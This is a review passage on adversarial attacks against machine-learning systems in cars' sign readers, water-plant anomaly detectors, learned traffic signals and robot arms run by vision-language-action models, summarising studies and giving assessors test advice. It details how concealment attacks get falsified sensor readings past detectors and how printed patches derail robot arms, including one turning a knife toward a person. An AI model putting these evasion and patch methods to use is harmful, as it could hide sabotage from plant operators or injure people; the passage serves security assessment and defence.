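Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to attacks on research networks, using success rates measured at each distance. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second. Even with white-box access, the estimated success of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, that of FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, and that of SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%.

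SIB also has an appearing version, which creates a false stop sign instead of hiding a real one. On networks that neither version was designed on, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one. These figures were calculated from research networks, not measured on cars, but they suggest that anyone assessing a car with sign memory should test appearing attacks first.

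Memory does not fully explain the results on the four cars. C1 resisted every attack without sign memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory as a possible major factor but say they cannot explain why C2's stop-sign detection was so vulnerable. The cars' networks may differ in how easily a pattern designed for another network fools them.

The moments are also unlikely to be independent, because a detector's misses tend to cluster. In the extreme case, a pattern works at every moment on 90% of approaches and at no moment on the rest. The hiding attack then succeeds 90% of the time, however many moments there are. Clustering also shrinks the appearing attack's advantage.

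### What a slow drive past a sign leaves open

The low speed probably made the attacks less likely to work. At 5 mph, a car spends six times as long approaching the sign as it would at 30 mph, so it has six times as many chances to detect and store the sign. With a storage time of one second, the hiding attack in the table works 24% of the time at 5 mph but 79% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 combinations that failed in the car park might therefore succeed on a road.

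A second problem is that any display before the stop line counts as a success for the car, even if it comes too late for the car to stop. At 5 mph, a car can stop in less than half a metre, so a late detection does no harm, but at 30 mph it needs about 15 metres, so detecting the sign only 8 metres away is too late.

This changes the estimates considerably. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fooled the network they were designed on in at least 99.9% of frames beyond 20 metres and 65.4% between 15 and 20 metres, but in only 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. If *t* is one second, the stickers have, by the formula, a 15% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at 30 mph and an 85% chance of hiding it until the car is 15 metres away, which is all an attacker needs. If *t* is 0.05 seconds, the 85% chance falls to 4%. An assessor therefore needs to measure how quickly the car stores a sign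 and from what distance.

Three runs per combination are also very few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs of each test would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. They kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, so the results do not cover dusk, rain or headlights.

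The study recorded only the sign pictures that the four cars showed on their dashboards. It did not test how any of the cars would act on a sign, such as by stopping by itself, and it did not measure collisions or near misses. A driver who saw the altered stop sign through the windscreen could still obey it. The danger is greater in a car that brakes or changes speed in response to the signs it reads.

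Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high. They added up the sales of all five brands on their list, although they tested only four, and assumed that every model of a brand reads signs the same way. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19% even under that assumption.

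The researchers put the test signs up temporarily on a roof, so the signs did not appear on any map, and stored map data cannot explain why the attacks failed. On a public road, a car that checks the signs its camera detects against a map might resist more attacks, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of the brands they tested does this.

### Newer tests

In the most recent test on production cars found in searches, from November 2025, Ma and colleagues tested whether cars from two leading brands would mistake pictures resembling logos and graffiti for traffic signs. They made ten passes per scenario. The cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time, across two types of sign and several positions, even though the researchers had no access to either car's network. This supports the prediction that appearing attacks, which make a car detect something that isn't there, are easier.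 Sign memory may have helped, but pictures designed to fool one research network also worked well on others, so the test does not show how much each factor contributed.

As in the 2024 study, the outcome measured on the real cars was the sign they displayed. Ma and colleagues studied braking separately in a simulator, where their false signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time. Whether either production car would have braked depends on how its manufacturer uses the detected sign. A car that only shows the sign to the driver will not brake in response, but one that obeys a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

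Searches found no test published in 2026 of the driving software in a car on sale, though some experiments that year involved familiar cars. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was used only to carry a camera along a closed road on which the researchers had chalked rough outlines of computed patterns. MapTR, a research network that draws a map of the road from camera images, analysed the footage afterwards. Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern, filmed it with their own six-camera rig, and tested whether research networks could detect it in the pictures, using 150 samples for each paint scheme. Neither experiment is evidence about the software that Tesla or Audi sells.

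## Testing networks that read plant and traffic-signal data

The sensor readings an attacker can falsify depend on where they broke into the plant's data network. The sensors send their readings to programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run the pumps and valves. The controllers pass the readings to a central supervisory computer, where an anomaly detector may check them. An attacker who takes over one controller can alter only the readings that pass through it.

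The false readings also have to agree with the ones the attacker cannot alter. Suppose a tank has a base of 10 square metres, and water flows in at 60 cubic metres an hour and out at 40. The level should rise by two metres an hour. If the attacker freezes the level reading while the flow meters still report correctly, the reading is 33 centimetres too low after ten minutes, and a detector that has learned how level and flow are related can flag the mismatch. A false value can be far from the true one if it fits the rest of the data, because nobody compares the two by eye.

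The attacker also has to calculate each false value before the next reading is due, as Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. By contrast, someone who prints a patch for a road sign can spend days on the design.

### How a concealment attack works

Many plant detectors use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it only on readings from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings accurately and unusual ones badly. For *n* sensors with readings *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and reproductions *x̂*<sub>*i*</sub>, the reconstruction error is

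(1/*n*) Σ (*x̂*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)².

The detector raises an alarm when this error, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold θ. In the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked, 99.5% of the training errors were below θ.

During a concealment attack, the true readings would set off the alarm, so the attacker looks for changes *d*<sub>*i*</sub> that satisfy

(1/*n*) Σ (*x̂*<sub>*i*</sub> − (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *d*<sub>*i*</sub>))² < θ,

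where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is zero for every sensor out of the attacker's reach. The reproductions *x̂*<sub>*i*</sub> now come from the altered readings, so changing one reading can also change the error on others.

Averaging over all the sensors helps the attacker. One later experiment used 39 readings and a threshold of about 0.0024. If the readings run from 0 to 1 and the network reproduces all but one of them perfectly, the remaining one can be wrong by 0.3 without setting off the alarm. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that a very flexible network may reproduce slightly falsified readings almost as well as real ones, which makes small changes harder to detect.

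### Hiding a disturbance does not cause one

A concealment attack only removes a warning, so an attacker who wants to cause damage must also disturb the plant. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, did both without machine learning. It changed the speed of the centrifuges and sent the monitoring system false readings that made the plant appear to be running normally. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, describe the false readings as a replay of a valid system state. A neural network that checks whether readings are consistent with one another makes this kind of deception harder, and the adversarial attacks below are designed to get false readings past such a network.

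Concealment adds more risk when the detector is better. Perfect concealment makes a miss 3.3 times as likely if the detector normally misses 30% of disturbances, and 100 times as likely if it normally misses 1%. The added risk is therefore greatest for an operator who has removed other alarms because the network works so well.

### Four sensors out of 82

Erba and colleagues tested concealment on two datasets. WADI is a small but real water distribution network at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and the researchers used readings taken every second from 82 of its sensors. BATADAL is a simulated water network with 43 readings every 15 minutes. Both datasets include periods when someone deliberately disturbed the process.

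The researchers measured recall, the share of readings taken during a disturbance that the detector flags. They compared three attacks. The first replays readings from an earlier, normal day. The second, a white-box search, replaces the most suspicious readings with more ordinary values until the error falls below the threshold. The third, a black-box attack, uses the attacker's own autoencoder, trained on intercepted normal data, to make the readings look normal.

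| Readings the attacker can alter | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, those of one controller | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, those of one controller | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The best-known result, 0.12, required altering only four sensors. The computed attacks are most useful to someone who controls a small part of the plant. An attacker with full control does not need machine learning, since replaying recorded sensor data works at least as well.

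Erba and colleagues also report that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, because the replayed values are inconsistent with the real ones. That figure comes from the simulated network and sets of sensors the researchers selected. But in the same simulation, replaying one controller's readings cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36, and on WADI, replay helped the attacker with as few as three selected sensors. An assessor should not treat 95% as a safety margin for another plant.

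A recall of 0.12 means that the detector flags 12% of the readings taken during attacks, not that it misses 88% of attacks. A ten-minute disturbance on WADI produces 600 sets of readings, of which the detector would flag 72 on average, and operators need only one alarm to learn of the disturbance. However, the flagged readings could be spread over all 15 recorded disturbances or fall within just two, leaving the other 13 undetected. A test report should therefore give the share of disturbances that raised no alarm, and how long the first alarm took in the rest.

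The black-box attack took about 0.005 seconds per set of readings, well within the one-second deadline. The white-box search averaged 0.6 seconds on WADI, but varied enough that it would sometimes miss the deadline. The black-box attack also needed little data, cutting recall on WADI to 0.24 with 16 hours of normal readings.

The researchers then ran the detector live on the WADI equipment. They caused five disturbances lasting one to 22 minutes, and both computed attacks hid all of them. In this test, though, the attacker could alter every reading, and the researchers changed the values themselves instead of breaking into the network. The detector had raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal running. Operators who get that many false alarms may ignore a real one, with or without an attack.

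Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, counted how many sensors an attacker needs to hide a disturbance from a detector. They used recordings from SWaT, a small treatment plant at the same university that produces five gallons of drinking water a minute. The attacker needed an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors that the detector monitored, or 3.74 of 26 when it also monitored the states of pumps and valves. For one disturbance, a single flow sensor was enough. The attacks are white-box and assume that the attacker can predict how the plant will respond to the sabotage.

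### Why evading the detector can undo the attack

Kravchik and Shabtai reached almost the opposite conclusion. They took 18 recorded SWaT attacks in which false sensor readings had caused the disturbance, and searched for versions that would evade their detector. The attacker had white-box access and could alter several sensors.

In one of these attacks, a false high reading from a level sensor makes the controller drain a tank too far. When the detector monitored only that sensor, the search found a false reading that was still high but raised no alarm. When the detector monitored one more reading, the search still found values that raised no alarm, but they no longer made the controller drain the tank. The other attacks were at least as hard to disguise, and when the researchers limited the changes to 0.05, every search failed.

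The two findings are compatible because the false readings go to different places. Erba and colleagues' attacker alters data on its way from the controller to the detector, so the false values only have to look normal. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker alters the reading before it reaches the controller. The controller and the detector then receive the same false value, which has to look normal and also make the controller do something harmful.

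Suppose the controller of the tank described earlier stops the inlet pump when the level reading reaches four metres. An attacker who falsifies that reading to cause an overflow has to keep it below four metres. But the reading also has to rise by two metres an hour, as the flow meters imply, to avoid detection. A reading that rises at that rate soon reaches four metres, and the controller stops the pump. An attacker who can switch the pump on directly doesn't need to keep the level reading low, and can send the detector readings from a quiet day.

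The conflict disappears if the attacker also controls the inlet flow meter, since a lower reported inflow would explain a steady level. The protection therefore depends on the detector having at least one related reading that the attacker cannot alter. Kravchik and Shabtai could not test their altered readings on the plant, and they acknowledge that attacks not in the recordings might be easier to hide. A detector that takes its readings from the controllers is exposed to anyone who takes over a controller, so an assessor should trace where the detector gets its data.

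### Getting past fixed rules as well

Plants often use simple rules alongside the neural network. One of SWaT's rules requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the tank level falling to 500 millimetres. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to deceive the network and the rules.

The researchers altered sensor readings by up to 10% and changed the reported states of pumps and valves. The network's accuracy on SWaT fell from 89.40% to 28.84%, but the rules flagged 88.12% of the altered data. One rule accounted for 71.28% of these detections, and seven rules flagged nothing. The researchers then searched for combinations of pump and valve states that broke no rule. The search only required knowing whether each combination passed. With these combinations, the altered data passed the rules and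 the network's accuracy was 39.56%.

Most of that loss of accuracy came from false alarms. The network's recall was 0.86 without any attack, 0.84 after the first and 0.76 after the second, so it still flagged most readings taken during real disturbances. Altering only the sensor values, by 1%, hid more of the disturbances and cut recall to 0.53. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that an attacker can make the detector useless by flooding operators with false alarms, which is a different danger from missed disturbances. Jia and colleagues did not test whether false alarms or missed disturbances could lead to damage at the plant.

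Rules are also weaker against ordinary sabotage than the 88.12% suggests. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which automatically derived rules flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks in the SWaT recordings. The rest either took place where the plant had no suitable sensor or stayed within normal variation. Jia and colleagues' first attack was easy to catch because its altered data showed pumps and valves in states that made no sense.

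Attackers can also build physical relations into the search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) finds weighted sums of readings that stay close to zero in normal operation, and allows only changes that preserve them. With the same limit on the total change, this attack scored 91.2 for effectiveness on SWaT but 25.6 on WADI, so a result from one water plant doesn't reliably predict the result at another. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a strict physical law, such as the conservation of water in a tank, reduces the attacker's options.

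### From recordings to working equipment

Most of these experiments added false values to already recorded data. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) examined whether an attacker could do the same in a running plant. Jia and colleagues' attack alters a whole sequence of past readings to hide the current one. In practice, the attacker would have to know the later readings in advance or change values the plant had already stored.

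Erba and colleagues then ran 25 concealment attacks on a simulated water network with realistic data traffic. The effect was often small. When an attacker drained a tank by switching off its pumps, the black-box network reduced the detector's recall from 0.86 to 0.81. When a false level reading drained the same tank, the black-box network reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.80. Some replays made the detector flag more readings. The largest proportional drop in recall, from 0.25 to 0.05, was partly accidental because replaying whole network messages caused an error that froze some readings. The simulated plant and the detector's settings differed from those used in 2020, so the data traffic may not be the only reason for the weaker results.

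In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) used real industrial equipment, a rig with a Siemens controller that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. Their attack delays messages to the valves without changing the messages' contents. Two neural networks, trained in simulation, choose when to attack and which messages to delay. The delays themselves disturb the process, which a purely concealing attack does not do.

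Five detectors flagged 84% to 99% of crude, random delays. They still flagged about 70% of the delays from a trained attacker that had no knowledge of them, so alarms would have been frequent. With full knowledge of the detectors, the attacker reduced that share almost to zero. In validation runs at the settings the researchers chose, output fell by 4.1% and valve movements rose by 7.9%. Those changes would wear out equipment and spoil batches, but they are far from injuring anyone. The researchers expect the method to work less well on fast-moving machinery and safety functions, where even a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable.

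*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) also attacks timing by changing when messages reach a network-monitoring system. Neither attack falsifies a reading, so checking only the values may miss the interference.

Training on adversarial samples may help, though the evidence is thin. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 112,480 such samples and reported 95% accuracy on the SWaT attack recordings. They made the samples from those same recordings, so the test included no unfamiliar attacks. About 88% of the recorded readings were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 88% accurate.

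The table shows how much of this work involved equipment.

| Study | Equipment or data | What the attacker alters | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues, 2020 | Recordings, then a live test on a small water network | Readings sent to the detector | The researchers caused it separately |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | Recordings from a small treatment plant | Readings sent to the controller and the detector | Inferred from the recordings |
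| Zizzo and colleagues | Recordings from the same plant | Readings sent to the detector | Already in the recordings |
| Jia and colleagues | Recordings from both water systems | Sensor readings and reported pump and valve states | Not tested |
| Erba and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated water network | Data sent to controllers and the detector | Simulated |
| Pasikhani and colleagues | Industrial mixing rig | Timing of messages | Wear and lost output |

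None of these tests took place in a full-size plant, and none injured anyone or measured how likely an injury would be.

### When the network's output acts directly

A network that diagnoses faults affects what happens to a machine more directly than an anomaly detector does. Operators may keep a machine running until it breaks if the network rates a failing bearing as healthy, or stop the plant unnecessarily if it reports a fault that does not exist. The danger is greater when software schedules the repairs and no engineer inspects the machine.

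*ConfGuard* (2026) limits how far an attacker can shift such a prediction without detection. Its monitor checks a maintenance model's predictions against physics, and the largest undetected shift is *m*(*x*) + τ, where τ is the monitor's alarm threshold and *m*(*x*) depends on the readings. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose a physical formula gives a bearing 100 days of remaining life, the network predicts 110, and the monitor raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 20 days. The attacker can move the network's prediction anywhere between 80 and 120 days without raising the alarm, a shift of at most 30 days (the original 10-day difference plus the 20-day threshold). The limit fails if the attacker can also falsify the readings used in the formula.

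*ConfGuard* tests the limit against an attacker who knows the monitor and searches for the largest shift the monitor will allow. The size of that shift is more useful to an assessor than the share of wrong labels, because an error of a few days in a repair date may not matter, but an error of a few months could.

A network that sets a valve or a heater directly leaves even less time for correction. Searches found no test of an adversarial attack on a neural network controlling a real plant, so an assessor has to estimate the available time from the process itself. Suppose a reactor produces a steady 500 kilowatts of heat, its contents have the heat capacity of five tonnes of water, and it is 40 °C below its temperature limit. If false readings make the network cut the cooling by 10%, the contents warm by about 0.14 °C a minute and reach the limit in 4.7 hours. If the network halves the cooling,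 they reach it in 56 minutes. The assessor can compare these times with how often somebody checks the reactor and how quickly a separate shutdown system would act.

The findings about detectors do not necessarily apply to learned controllers. False input to a controller only has to look normal if the plant also has a separate detector. If that detector reads the same data as the controller, the attacker faces the conflict that Kravchik and Shabtai found.

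### Learned traffic signals

Some experimental traffic signals use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which green light will reduce waiting most. Vehicles may report their positions and speeds to the network. An attacker can then send false reports by radio without touching the signal.

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) trained a group of simulated vehicles to send false reports that would shorten their own journeys. The vehicles' total travel time fell significantly, but the benefit shrank as more vehicles joined. That limits how far selfish drivers would spread the practice, but it would not deter someone who wants to cause a traffic jam. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies an attacker who knows very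 little about the controller, which is closer to what an outsider at the roadside would know.

False reports cause serious delay when they cut a road's green time below what its traffic needs. Suppose 800 cars an hour arrive on a road that could carry 1,800 an hour if its light were always green. The light must then be green at least 44% of the time. If false reports reduce its green time from 55% to 46%, drivers wait somewhat longer but the queue can still clear. If they reduce it to 35%, only 630 cars an hour get through and the queue grows by 170 an hour. After half an hour, 85 cars are waiting in a line about 600 metres long, and the last driver will wait eight minutes.

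A false traffic forecast can have the same effect. If false counts make a network predict 600 cars an hour instead of 800, a signal plan based on the forecast might also give the road 35% of the green time. The queue would reach about 42 cars if the controller corrected the plan after 15 minutes, but 170 if it kept the plan for an hour. A false forecast therefore does less harm where live counts can quickly override it.

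### Why congestion is likelier than a crash

A learned controller usually chooses from a fixed list of signal phases, each containing only compatible movements, so the network has no output that gives conflicting movements a green light at the same time. Ordinary software normally sets the minimum green time and the length of the yellow light.

The conflict monitor protects against faults in that software. It is a separate device in the roadside cabinet that measures the voltage on the lamp circuits to detect which greens are lit, and checks them against a stored list of greens that may appear together. If a forbidden pair stays lit for more than about half a second, the monitor overrides the signal controller and sets the lights flashing until a technician resets it. False vehicle reports cannot affect its checks because it does not use traffic data.

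The monitor does not check whether a permitted signal plan is sensible. It would allow a green light for an empty road while 85 cars queue on another. People could be hurt if that queue delays an ambulance or reaches a motorway, where drivers arrive at speed. Flashing lights also carry some risk, because drivers have to work out who goes first. But to trigger them, an attacker would have to cause a forbidden combination of signals or another electrical fault, which requires access to the controller or the cabinet, not just a false report.

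An assessor should test the conflict monitor separately, with the learned controller disconnected, and then look for junctions where a long queue would be dangerous. For each of these, the assessor should simulate an attack and measure how long the queue takes to reach the motorway or block the next junction, because the average delay across a city could stay low while one exit ramp fills up.

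## Testing robots and vehicles run by vision-language models

A conflict monitor can protect a junction because engineers can list every pair of green lights that must never appear together. Nobody can list every unsafe movement of a robot arm, which can reach the same cup along countless paths, some of which would hit a person's hand. Many new robots also have fewer intermediate steps to check for mistakes, because a single network turns camera images directly into movement.

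### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Vision-language-action models, such as the driving program SimLingo, also control robot arms from written instructions such as "put the bottle in the pot". Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe the steps inside OpenVLA, a widely studied open model. A vision encoder converts the image *x* into lists of numbers that each describe part of the picture, and a projector converts those into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the instruction *c* together, as if they were one long sentence. Finally, an action head turns the result into a movement command *y*:

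*y* = action(language(project(vision(*x*)), words(*c*)))

The command usually consists of seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper, three for how far to turn it, and one for whether to open or close it. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new image and the model calculates the next command. A faster version, OpenVLA-OFT, produces eight commands at a time, and the robot carries out 20 a second, so each batch lasts 0.4 seconds.

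An engineer testing a conventional driving program can compare the detector's list of boxes with what is on the street, but OpenVLA produces no such list. If a robot arm reaches towards a person, the engineer can't tell from the command alone whether the network missed the person, mistook a hand for the cup it was meant to pick up, or recognised both and chose a bad path. OpenVLA also has no tracker to keep following an object through a few bad frames. An assessor can still check the command against limits on position and speed, but somebody has to set those limits first.

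Some other machines use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input but outputs only text. It might output "brake", and conventional software then applies the brakes. An engineer can check a word more easily than seven numbers, but the model may also follow written instructions that appear in the scene.

### Defining harm before counting it

Most attacks on robots count how often the robot fails its task. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, instead started from ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for robots that work beside people, and derived three conditions for safe behaviour:

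- **Distance:** while the robot holds a hazardous tool, its gripper stays further than a set distance from any person, or ‖*p*<sub>gripper</sub> − *p*<sub>person</sub>‖ > *d*<sub>min</sub>.
- **Speed:** neither the gripper nor the object it handles exceeds its speed limit.
- **Contact:** the robot touches nothing on a list of forbidden objects.

The researchers sorted violations into three classes by how badly they could hurt someone, and designed three simulated tasks for each class. The table gives two success rates because the paper's summary does not match its results for the individual tasks.

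| Class | What the robot does wrong | Example task | Attack success in the summary | Average of the task results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Brings a hazardous tool too close to a person | Cut an apple with a knife | 52% | 72% |
| Dangerous | Moves too fast near a person, or releases an object too early | Place a cup on a plate | 67% | 52% |
| Risky | Hits something it should not touch, with nobody nearby | Put a sponge in the sink | 50% | 50% |

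The mismatch matters because the dangerous class looks easiest to cause in the summary, while the critical class, which involves knives, looks easiest in the task results. The averages also combine very different success rates. The attack succeeded every time when the robot was opening a box with scissors, but in only 10% to 20% of runs when it was placing a cup on a plate.

These rates come from white-box attacks on two small networks, ACT and Baku. The attacker alters the camera images after capture, for example through a tampered camera or the wireless link to a remote server, so the attack is digital, not physical. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained a separate network to choose a direction of movement for each image that would bring the robot closer to a violation. The attack then altered the pixels until the robot's own network produced a movement in that direction.

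The attack worked much less often when the attacker had less access. Its success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10% when Huang and colleagues designed it on a substitute network. Altering fewer images reduced success less. In one task, changing about one image in three, chosen by how far the movement had progressed, worked as often as changing all of them.

The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot arm holding a knife, which ACT controlled under the instruction to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a person nearby and approached them. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Huang and colleagues applied the attack to recorded images, then replayed the resulting movements on the arm. Because this was an open-loop test, it does not show whether ACT would have corrected itself or strayed further if it had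 received new images as the knife moved.

A violation can occur without an injury, since a knife can come too close to someone without touching them, and the risky class involves no people. The three conditions also leave out force, which ISO/TS 15066 limits when a robot is allowed to touch people. A slow arm that pins somebody's hand against a table could meet the distance and speed conditions and still break a finger. An assessor who uses these classes should add a force limit.

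### Printed patches on real arms

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a physical attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and stood it in the work area, facing the overhead camera of an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

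| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

The attacker sees only the start of a run, 40 images by default, and uses them to design one fixed patch in under a minute on a powerful processor. The attack still requires partial knowledge of the network, including which parts of the image each word of the instruction draws on, so watching the robot is not enough.

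Wang and colleagues report no hardware trials with a plain patch of the same size, so some of the failures may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. In simulations in Han, Yao and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an ordinary picture with no attack in it raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. In simulations in Liu, Lin and colleagues' *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the largest drop caused by a random pattern was in one model's average success, from 95.5% to 62.3%. The same proportional drop would take success on the bottle task from 72% to about 47%, still far above the 12% recorded under attack, so the computed pattern probably caused most of the drop.

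### Why a failed task is not an injury

The arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment failed the bottle task 14 times in 50 with no adversarial patch in view. A robot fails if it misses the bottle, drops it beside the pot or runs out of time, and most such failures would hurt nobody. Wang and colleagues report the number of failures but not the arm's speed or how close it came to a person. Their results therefore show that a patch can make a robot useless, but not whether it can make the robot dangerous.

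Huang and colleagues' results show that an attack's effect on task success can differ greatly from its effect on safety. When ACT controlled the robot in the cup task, the attack reduced the success rate to zero but caused a safety violation in only 20% of runs. When Baku controlled the robot in a task that involved putting an apple on a plate, the success rate fell by only a fifth, but 70% of runs violated a safety condition. A robot that delivers the apple too fast still completes the task, so a test that counts only task failures would miss the more dangerous of these two results.

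The danger also depends on how the robot fails. Han and colleagues printed a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and showed it to the camera of a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped while the patch was in view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. The paper doesn't report the number of trials. Stopping was harmless in this task, but it might cause injury if the arm were holding a pan over a flame or pressing on somebody's hand. Han and colleagues also made the arm move forward when it should not have, which could be more dangerous than stopping when people are nearby.

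Designing the patch required access only to the robot's movement commands, not to the network's parameters. But it took about 205,000 queries at the default settings, so an attacker would need a copy of the network to experiment on. Such a copy is easy to get if the model is open and much harder to get if it is a manufacturer's private one.

### Using one patch on different robots

Attacks on robots have varied greatly in how well they work against models they weren't designed on. In simulation, Lu and colleagues' patch, designed on OpenVLA, cut a closely related model's success rate from 98% to 6%. But it cut the success rate of π0, a model with a different architecture and training, only from 92% to 86%. In a few trials on a real robot, the patch made every task fail.

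Liu and colleagues attacked π0 far more successfully in November 2026. They designed their patch using FastWAM, a model that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. In simulation, the patch cut π0's success rate from 93% to about 25%, while a random pattern in the same place cut it to 76%. The patch also worked on three other models, though less well on some.

Much of the improvement seems to come from where the patch lies. Lu and colleagues kept theirs clear of the objects, while Liu and colleagues put theirs under the object the robot had to pick up. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch to the middle of the table, π0 succeeded in about 50% of runs. Lu and colleagues' method, applied to FastWAM with the patch under the object, cut π0's success to 49%. A test with the patch in only one corner could therefore make a robot look much safer than it is.

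An attacker can also choose which part of a job to disrupt by choosing where to place the patch. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. In 87% to 90% of the runs that failed, the robot had already dealt with the first object correctly. If this also holds on real robots, an attacker could let a robot handle plates normally and disrupt only the step where it handles a hot pan. Liu and colleagues also disrupted a real robot with printed patches, but all the rates above come from simulation.

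A result labelled "physical" in a table may come from a simulation. Lu et al. and Han et al. both use the word for simulated tests of patches they designed on a model trained with real-world recordings.

### What smoothing can and cannot remove

Robot controllers often smooth a network's commands before the motors receive them, by averaging several commands or limiting how quickly the speed can change. Huang and colleagues note that abrupt movements are easier to counter with limits on speed and acceleration. Searches found no test of how much smoothing weakens an attack on a real arm, but simple arithmetic shows which errors it should reduce.

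Suppose a robot arm carries out 20 movement commands a second and its controller averages the last five. Without averaging, an attack that shifts one command 10 millimetres to the side adds a sideways speed of 0.2 metres a second for a twentieth of a second. Averaging spreads the shift over five commands of 2 millimetres each, which lowers the added speed to 0.04 metres a second, but the arm still ends up 10 millimetres off course. Averaging also cuts each error to a fifth when the attack alternates between left and right. It doesn't reduce the error when the attack shifts every command 10 millimetres to the left, and the arm then drifts 20 centimetres in a second.

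Smoothing should therefore help most against sudden jerks, which break the speed condition, and least against a steady drift that carries a knife towards somebody. Wang and colleagues designed their patch to turn the arm sharply, so smoothing might weaken it. Huang and colleagues' attack on ACT changed the direction of movement very little from one command to the next, so smoothing would leave it mostly intact.

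The errors an adversarial patch causes also tend to point in the same direction. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, compared the errors in successive batches of commands on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On a set of long tasks, the mean was 0.81 for errors from an adversarial patch and 0.37 for errors from a random pattern. Averaging would therefore cancel much less of the error from the adversarial patch.

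### Effects that outlast the patch

Covering or removing a patch leaves the arm wherever the attack has moved it. To measure the lasting effect, Wu and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with a patch added to the camera images, then removed the patch at a chosen moment and let the robot continue. They counted the robot as recovered if it finished the task in the remaining steps.

They compared the patch with three controls. Two added errors of the same size to the robot's commands without a patch, one in a new random direction each time and the other in the same direction throughout. The third was a random pattern in the same place as the patch. The table gives the share of runs that recovered on the long tasks, counting time from when the patch first clearly changed the robot's commands.

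| Time until removal | Adversarial patch | Errors in random directions | Errors in one direction | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

All of these runs succeeded without interference. Neither the size of the errors nor a constant direction explains the damage, since the controls matched both and most of those runs recovered. The patch seems to push the arm into positions that are particularly hard for the network to continue from, though Wu and colleagues could not identify why. A second set of tasks gave a similar result after two seconds, with 39.3% of runs recovering from the patch and 85.4% from errors in one direction.

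The failures were mild. Every failed run ran out of steps and no object left the work area, so some robots might have finished with more time. On the long tasks, however, the arm was in contact with its surroundings for an average of 8.9 steps after the patch, compared with 0.5 without interference. The simulation contained no people, but this contact might matter if the surroundings included one.

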